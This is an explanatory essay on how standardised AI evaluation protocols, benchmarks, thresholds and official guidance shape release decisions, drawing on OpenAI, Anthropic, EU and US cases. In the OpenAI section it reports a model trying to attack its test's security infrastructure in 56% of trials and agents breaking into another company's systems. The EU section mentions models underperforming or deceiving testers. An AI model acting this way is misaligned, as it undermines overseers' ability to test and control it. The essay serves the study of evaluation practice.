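# Do standardised evaluation protocols improve or narrow the evidence behind AI safety decisions?

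## What is fixed when an evaluation is standardised

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, used to find out what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent testing organisations run others. The results inform decisions. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that it uses them to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what its next round of safety training should address.

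Standardising an evaluation means fixing some part of it in advance and reusing that part across models or testers. Supporters expect this to produce results that others can compare and check, while critics expect it to favour whatever is easy to score and leave some dangers unexamined. Who is right may depend on which part is fixed, so it helps to separate the parts first.

### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them, such as several hundred chemistry questions with an answer key. An evaluation protocol includes the items and scoring, plus the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the reporting, so two teams can run the same benchmark under different protocols and get different scores. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools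 and settings to bring out what a model can do, since a model that fails on a vague instruction may succeed on a clear one. A threshold is a level of capability or risk that triggers a safeguard, a restriction or a halt.

Under a standardised protocol, testers set their procedures in advance and share them across models or evaluators. Sharing the procedures matters as much as setting them in advance. A team that preregisters its method, writing it down before collecting any data, has committed to that method, but if nobody else adopts it, no other team will have results from the same method to compare.

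Evaluations also differ in what they measure. For hacking, a capability test shows whether a model can break into a computer system when told to. A behaviour test shows what the model tends to do, such as whether it breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch. A safeguard test shows whether the developer's protective measures hold when a user tries to get round them. Anthropic reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and classes capability tests separately.

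One test can produce findings about both capability and behaviour. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scale tested about 30 models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time and the best about 67% of the time, which is a finding about capability. The researchers also found that models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this behaviour.

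### Four things a rule can fix

A rule can fix what testers must report, how they run the test, which items they use, or what score triggers action.

A reporting rule lets testers run an evaluation however they like, provided they all disclose the same details. Noam Brown, a vice-president for research at OpenAI, asked for something similar in Seoul in July 2026. *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고* (김, 2026) reports that he wanted developers to publish the cost, the time and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) behind a result instead of a single score.

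Standardisation can also set rules for how a test is run. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for methods of benchmarking and of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The aim, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), is to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and jurisdictions. Such standards usually go through several years of review and voting before publication.

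Other schemes fix the test items. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University tested 24 language models on the same five benchmarks, which together covered six categories of risk, including fraud, harassment and deception. In the summer of 2026, NIST began a voluntary programme called AITE, in which outside organisations submit models for testing on data the agency keeps private. The first version has few datasets and tasks, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency cautions against reading too much into early results.

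A rule on scores sets what must happen when a model gets a particular result. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that solves more than a given share of hacking tasks, or a regulator might require the developer to do so.

People who argue about "standardisation" often have different items from this list in mind. Kaiyom and colleagues mean that all major models should be tested on the same public benchmarks. The Singapore proposal concerns method. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design evaluations that suit their own purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with reliance on one-size-fits-all tests. The draft therefore standardises the procedure for designing tests, and the tests themselves can differ.

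The objections also have different targets. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* says that a limited set of standard tests can no longer easily establish that a model is safe, partly because models now use tools and hold long conversations. A user may, for example, extract harmful information by rephrasing a request over many turns, which a single-question test would miss. This is a serious objection to relying on a fixed set of single questions, but not to requiring every tester to disclose how many turns the test allowed.

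### A hacking test, fixed one part at a time

Suppose two developers, A and B, each want to know whether their new model can break into computer systems. Each chooses its own fifty tasks, in which the model must get into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, both models succeed on one try in ten at every task in either set.

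Suppose two developers' models each have a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on a single try. Developer A allows ten tries per task and counts the task as solved if any try succeeds, while Developer B allows one. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on a single try. A would therefore report a success rate of about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and B would report 10%. A reader comparing the two announcements could conclude that A's model is more than six times as good at hacking, although the two models are equally good.

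With a shared report template, both developers report the number of tries, the tools, the computing budget and the state of the model's safeguards. Readers can see that the 65% and the 10% came from different tests, and with some assumptions they can estimate what B's model would have scored on ten tries. The developers give up little beyond some staff time and the option of publishing a score without these details. A smaller drawback is that the template leaves out anything it has no field for, so a tester who noticed something odd in one session may have nowhere to record it.

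**A shared harness and number of attempts.** A and B next agree on one harness and ten tries per task. Each developer can now follow its own models from one version to the next, but comparing A with B is still unreliable because their tasks differ. If B switched to harder tasks, on which its model succeeds on one try in fifty, B would score about 18% over ten tries, against A's 65%, even if the two models were identical.

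At this stage, developers lose the freedom to fit the test to the model. If the agreed harness passes information in a format that B's model handles badly, the model's success rate on the original tasks might drop from one try in ten to one in twenty, and it would score about 40% after ten tries. A tester who was free to change the tools would have found the 65%. In a test of dangerous ability, this error is more worrying than an overestimate because it makes the model look safer than it is.

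**A shared task set.** If both models attempt the same fifty tasks in the same harness, a gap larger than chance would produce must reflect how the models perform on those tasks under those conditions. Outsiders with access to the tasks and the models can repeat the test. But a fixed task set limits which risks are tested. B's staff may suspect that their model is unusually good at tricking employees out of their passwords, and if all fifty tasks concern software flaws, checking this would require a further test. Models can also learn a shared task set. Max Fenkell, head of policy and government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they adapt to the particular questions, and that his company had held back the DualChem data for this reason.

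**A shared pass mark.** Finally, a regulator decides that a model which solves half the tasks or more may not go on general release. The test measures a dangerous ability, so a model passes by scoring below the mark. Everyone knows the consequence before the test begins, and neither developer can move the mark after seeing a score it dislikes. But decision-makers lose some room for judgement, especially when a score is close to the mark. With fifty tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, from √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50). Two equally able models could easily solve 23 and 27 tasks, and only the one that solved 23 could go on general release.

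The pass mark also magnifies the effect of testers' earlier choices. B's model passes with a score of 40% in the harness that did not suit it. In a harness that suited it, it would have scored about 65% and not been released.

### What current guidance contains

Two official documents from 2026 cover much of this topic. The American one, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. NIST called the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

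The draft has a glossary and three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. According to a trade-press summary, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and to state whether a benchmark measures that thing directly or is only a proxy for it. It also advises them to think carefully before giving a model internet access, because the model may look up the answers. Evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores and should not claim more than the benchmark supports. NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful where tasks are structured,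 verifiable and stable over time, and less useful where the judgement is subjective or people take part in the test.

NIST said in January that it expected to issue guidance on other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 it opened comments on one such draft, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which an executive order now requires US agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence in official communications (Executive Gov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). To match, the centre behind AI 800-2 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

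The other document comes from an international body, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that links institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to seek common ground on automated evaluation, and NIST (2026) described the preliminary consensus there as close to its own draft. The finished guidance coincided with a further meeting in Seoul, which Britain's AI Security Institute announced on 23 July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

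The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that made the model. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and several other types of test. It goes through the work in order: deciding why to test, defining what to measure, surveying the available benchmarks, designing the protocol, running it, and looking for faults. It sets out three principles for designing the protocol.

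- *Comparability*: the protocol should allow a meaningful comparison across models, versions or dates. The Network wants scoring to be the same for every model, but lets the aim of the test decide how strictly to fix the prompts and settings.
- *External validity*: conditions in the test should resemble, as far as is practical, those in which people will use the model. A test of a customer-service assistant should look like a customer's conversation.
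- *Cost control*: evaluators should choose a number of items and trials that gives enough statistical power for the money. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

A tester cannot always satisfy all three. In the hacking example, a harness tuned to each model may come closer to what a determined attacker would build, but it costs more and weakens the comparison between A and B.

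Most of the Network's detailed advice concerns records. It advises testers to keep full logs and note the model version, the provider that served the model, the version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration. When they tune a protocol to bring out a model's ability, they should document every change and use different items for tuning than for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. In the hacking test, for example, only ten to fifteen of the fifty tasks would remain for the final score, and the standard error of a score near 50% would grow from 7 percentage points to between 13 and 16.

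The Network also recommends shared software, naming Inspect and Moonshot, which query models, handle errors and log results in a uniform way. It does not prescribe a task set, and it sets no pass mark because interpreting results is outside the document's scope. For many settings, it asks testers to state and justify their choice but does not tell them what to choose. Of the four parts, this guidance therefore fixes much of the reporting and some of the procedure. Some readers of the American draft wanted it to cover more. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to address evaluation for certification, arguing that results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting.

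### Adding evidence or displacing it

Whether a fixed part helps depends on what decision-makers would have had without it, and that may not be much. In 2024 Kaiyom and colleagues found no mechanism to ensure that major models faced the existing safety benchmarks. They cited Röttger and colleagues, who found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results generally chose a narrow set of tests, and outsiders could not corroborate the independent evaluators' findings. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard reported in November 2026. Even a modest shared requirement could therefore give decision-makers new evidence.

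Standardisation can still displace evidence, because testers have limited time and money, and a required test takes hours they could have used to follow up a suspicion. The Network itself warns that deciding to automate scoring can push testers towards what a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they set out to measure. The effect could differ between a report template, a harness, a task set and a pass mark, so each has to be assessed separately for whether fixing it adds to the evidence decision-makers would otherwise have or displaces some of it.

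## How test results enter a decision to release a model

A release decision normally begins with a threat model, an account of who or what could do harm with an AI model and how. Testers choose a test relevant to the threat, run it and compare the score with a threshold. Someone then judges what the comparison means, and the developer releases the model, adds safeguards or delays the release. Evidence can be lost at each of these steps.

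### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence and the safeguards that followed.

OpenAI's threat model was that malicious people might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, or that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI based one test of the second danger on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack it in 56% of tests with its production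 safeguards off, and Astra never did. Testers can only design a test like this once somebody has thought of the danger, so they gather no such evidence about dangers missing from the threat model.

OpenAI's tests for misuse risk included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Critical level concerns previously unknown flaws, and even a perfect ExploitBench result would not show whether a model can find these for itself.

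Astra scored 100%, so the result could not show how much harder a task it could have solved. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, meaning that test items or answers might have been in the training data. Its staff built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. This discovery is close to what the Critical level describes, but a score that counted only successful attacks would not have recorded it.

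A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI sets no benchmark score for either condition and doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Neither condition includes cost, so Astra's low token use doesn't directly affect whether it meets them, although a cheap attack is more dangerous than an expensive one.

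OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to decide whether the results justified the designation. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that Astra met the threshold. It did not explain in its announcement how it generalised from these targets to "many" critical systems, or say whether any of its staff disagreed.

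OpenAI had also taken precautions before it was sure that a model had reached a given capability level. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments did not allow it to rule out Critical capability. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution for High, the level below Critical. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach High.

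Astra reached the Critical level, but OpenAI could still release it if it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backed up these refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. It judged the safeguards sufficient for release and planned to restrict the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It did not state a minimum refusal rate that a model had to reach.

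The benchmarks do not seem to have narrowed the evidence in this case. When ExploitBench stopped being informative, OpenAI built another test and brought in experts. A company with a fixed list of tests and a deadline might have stopped testing after the 100% score.

### Why extra evidence should help

The statistician I. J. Good's 1967 paper "On the Principle of Total Evidence" helps show when a fixed test can do damage. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931.

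Suppose a board must choose an act *a*, such as release or delay, without knowing the true state *s*, such as whether the model is dangerous. *U*(*a*, *s*) is the value of the outcome. If the board decides now, the best it can expect is

max over *a* of Σ P(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*), summing over *s*.

If it first sees a piece of evidence *e*, it can choose the best act for each possible result. Its expected value is then

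Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ P(*s* | *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*)], where the outer sum runs over *e*.

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the board could ignore the evidence and make the choice it would have made anyway. The second is larger if at least one possible result would lead the board to a better choice.

The argument holds only if the evidence takes no time, money or other resources to collect, collecting it does not change how well the available acts turn out, and the board updates its probabilities correctly. Sending a model to twenty outside teams might break the first two conditions, because it takes time and gives thieves more chances to steal the model. Wheeler describes the standard view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden drawback to learning. But Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the general conclusion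 is false because of what the proof presupposes.

Under those conditions, adding a fixed test to the existing evidence cannot make a rational decision worse on average. Critics who say that standardisation narrows the evidence therefore need to show that the test displaces other evidence. The test could use up time and money, the rules that come with it could make other evidence inadmissible or unnecessary, or decision-makers could focus on its score and neglect everything else.

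### Two review boards

In an example where all the numbers are invented, two boards review the same model. After its low scores on the fixed tests, there is still a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a harmless model is worth 10 units, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and delaying either is worth 0.

The first board sees only the scores. Release has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than delay, so the board releases the model.

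The second board has the same scores, plus a file of red-teamers' notes, staff reports on using the model and incident records. Suppose the file contains a serious warning for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If there is a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 30%, and the board delays the release. If there is none, the chance falls to about 1%, and the board releases the model. Before opening the file, the board can expect 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.55 units, compared with 4.5 for the first board.

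The second board will still make mistakes, and it delays a harmless model more often (9.5% of the time) than it stops a dangerous one (4% of the time). The file is still worth having because, in this example, releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as releasing a harmless one does good.

Suppose a regulator adds a compulsory test that takes half of the red team's time. The team's file then contains a warning for only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Without counting the new test's results, the value of the decision drops to about 6.0. The new test has to add at least 1.5 units to make up for this. It might easily do so if it covers a danger the red team had neglected, but it might add almost nothing if it repeats tests the developer has already run.

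A rule that requires the board to release any model with low scores could have a larger effect, because the file could not change the decision and the expected value would return to 4.5. But there can be good reasons to exclude evidence. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses an apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and following anti-discrimination rules that keep an applicant's sex out of a decision. A release board might want protection from a developer that assembles a flattering file to explain away a high score. A rule that lets the file delay a model with low scores, but never justify releasing one with high scores, would give that protection and keep the full expected value of 7.55 units in this example.

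The board could also be free to use the file but neglect it. If its members see a low score on the first page and skim the rest, they will release the model whatever the file contains, and the value is again 4.5. Good's proof does not cover this board because it assumes that people give all the evidence its proper weight. It also does not cover a board that takes a low score on hacking tasks as proof that a model is safe in general, and such a board could do worse with the score than without it. It is hard to show that a score has displaced other evidence in a real decision, because companies tend to publish their conclusions but not the discussions behind them.

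### What Anthropic uses when tests are saturated

A test is saturated when strong models all score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Reports still include the score, but the release decision has to be based on other evidence. Anthropic's recent practice provides examples of such evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers dangerous capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it evaluated under this version. *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), lists the main changes. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses set thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company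 must discuss how that affects the previous report.

This makes it harder for a single score to settle a decision, so a file like the second board's can have more influence. It also gives Anthropic more discretion. An outsider can much more easily check whether a model scored above 50% on a named test than whether the company weighed ten kinds of evidence sensibly.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, illustrates why Anthropic could not rely on scores alone. According to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the model solved about 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, with 30 tries at each. It scored 66% on another, CyberGym, with one try. The post quotes Anthropic as conceding that current benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber capability. It adds that the RSP had no formal cyber threshold at any level. If so, no score would have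 triggered a set response, even on an unsaturated benchmark.

As in the earlier hacking example, extra tries raise the score. A model with a 15% chance of success on each try will solve a task at least once in 30 independent tries more than 99% of the time. A near-perfect Cybench score shows that the model can eventually solve the tasks, but not whether it solves them occasionally or reliably. Some of the saturation may have come from the protocol, and scoring single tries could have kept Cybench informative for longer. The 66% score on CyberGym could still have been higher.

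Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff to assess how well a model can work autonomously. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a survey of internal model use after the automated tests of autonomy, and has a separate section for third-party assessments. Staff can draw on their experience of long, messy projects that no benchmark contains. But they work for the company whose model is under review, and their answers depend on how the company phrases the question and which employees it asks. Another laboratory could not repeat the survey as it could rerun a benchmark.

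Anthropic's later system cards rely heavily on comparison with other models. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own unwanted behaviour. The card reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties.

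This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive work, provided that both models took comparable tests. But the conclusion about Opus 5 depends on the earlier assessment of Fable 5, so any danger that the testers missed in Fable 5 could also be missed in Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted the logic of the comparison in *Claude Opus 5*, but objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that there was no sign of a fix.

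A developer also has more options than releasing or withholding a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one underlying model offered in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A capability score for the underlying model cannot show whether Fable 5.1 is safe to release, because that depends on how well the safeguards work.

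### The European code

The European Union lets developers choose their tests but sets requirements for how they run them. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary but meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

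The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as "a range of methods" that developers use throughout a model's life, and it sets no common test. It calls for valid and reproducible tests, and also for open-ended testing, in which testers may change their method in response to what they find. A developer that ran only a fixed benchmark, however carefully, would therefore fall short of the Code.

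Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risk that a model underperforms or deceives its testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Developers may need to give the model more computing time or better tools, or train it further for the test. The standard rises as methods improve, so a harness that was adequate one year may not be the next. This helps keep tests from becoming outdated, as they can under a fixed protocol, but makes results from different years harder to compare.

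Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Comparable performance on benchmarks is part of the test for similarity, so fixed scores can help a developer avoid an outside evaluation that might have found something the scores did not show.

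A practical reason for the exemption is that qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code already provides for cases where none are available, and if they had to examine every minor update, they would have less time for unfamiliar models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly recommends using benchmarks to decide which models should undergo more rigorous and costly evaluations. Both approaches work only if benchmarks identify the models that need closer examination. For example, if a model deceives users in an unusual way but has ordinary benchmark scores, the developer could skip the evaluation that would have revealed the deception.

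### The American order

The United States has taken a different approach, with an official benchmark and threshold that the public cannot see. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The War Department acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

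The order also directs the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Some press reports instead describe them as a period before public release, which could be later. Under the order's terms, the section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

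The White House did not publish the framework, though it told Axios that it had completed the document by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. An official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies met officials on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. However, the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* appeared, and the White House does not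 seem to have published it by early December.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model for it, but also prevents outsiders from checking what it measures. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the system with approvals for drugs and vehicles, where regulators combine measures such as published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine.

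It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. Forlini recounts that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service is more concerned about gaps that could arise if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

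On 9 October Mingyan Liu raised another objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch errors. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the official applying it would have had a part in the omission. She slightly overstates the director's role, since three departments develop the benchmark and the director must consult others. But everyone involved is a government official, so her point about the lack of outside validation still holds.

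Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time and resources, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Her proposal seems to have received no official reply.

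The government has not changed the order, as far as is publicly known, but it has since added other commitments. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors could add evidence that the classified benchmark does not cover, because the accord also concerns biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems unexpectedly.

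The US government's own review has held up at least some testing elsewhere. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, so the institute could not contribute findings on that model. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra before release. The gap in testing Mythos 5.1 resulted from the order of testing the White House wanted. Without that request, the British institute could have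 used the same benchmark and tested in parallel.

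## What identical test conditions reveal and hide

Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two results reflects the models rather than the testing conditions. It falls when, for example, one team gives its model better tools than another does.

Decision-makers often rely on the difference between two results, such as the scores of a new model and its predecessor. The argument for identical conditions is that a different set-up can change a score as much as a different model can. Developers choose their own set-ups and disclose little about them, so published scores can mislead people who compare them.

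Some release decisions depend on differences between models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, and the European code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to well-defended systems, regardless of what other models can do. To rule out that level, testers need the strongest available evidence about a single model, and test conditions suited to comparing models may not provide it.

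### Set-ups on a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Developers have often quoted their scores on it when releasing a model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared how three developers had run it. The person who wrote the post also wrote OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

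| Model | Tasks and trials | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of 5 trials | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 25 trials | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Average of 5 trials | Maximum reasoning effort |
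| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 tasks, average of 4 trials | Same method wherever OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, average of 10 trials | Command line, file operations and a submit tool |

Anthropic printed several of these scores side by side in the system card for Opus 4.6. The post's author considers only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores comparable. The way a test is run can change for mundane reasons. For example, a technical fault might spoil some of the planned trials in the rush before a launch, so the team reports an average of the rest.

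The number of trials probably matters least. In the earlier hacking example, Developer A counted a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeded, which raised its score. These developers instead averaged over their trials, which makes a score steadier but does not raise it on average. For a model that scores about 80% on 500 tasks, random variation between runs gives the average of *k* trials a standard error of at most √(0.8 × 0.2 / (500 × *k*)), or 0.8 percentage points for 5 trials and 0.4 for 25. Anthropic's switch from 5 trials to 25 would not, on its own, be a good reason to avoid comparing the scores.

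The choice of tasks can have a larger effect. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%. On a subset of 477, it would score 83.9% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 79.0% if it had solved them all. According to OpenAI, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its analysis, so the choice of subset could look like several months of progress. The real effect is probably smaller, because testers may leave out tasks for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, describes using the 484 tasks that the organisation had validated on its own infrastructure.

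Tools and reasoning could matter even more, since a model with reasoning switched on can work through a problem before it acts. The LessWrong post does not measure these effects, because its author compared descriptions of methods and did not rerun the models. Independent testers also change their set-ups. For example, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for this benchmark in February 2026.

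Changes in how developers combine several answers can also raise a score. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many wrong answers, its average score on that question is 40%, but the right answer will usually win a vote. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took a majority vote among 64 answers for its o1 model and among 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently stopped voting and added tools. OpenAI did warn in a footnote against directly comparing AIME results with and without tools.

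The post's author also claims that people are making deployment and safety decisions based on numbers they misunderstand, but does not name a release that depended on a misread SWE-bench score. Coding scores are at least indirectly connected to safety decisions. OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous coding as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A common set-up would not fix flaws in the tasks themselves, and OpenAI found faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited.

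### What published results leave out

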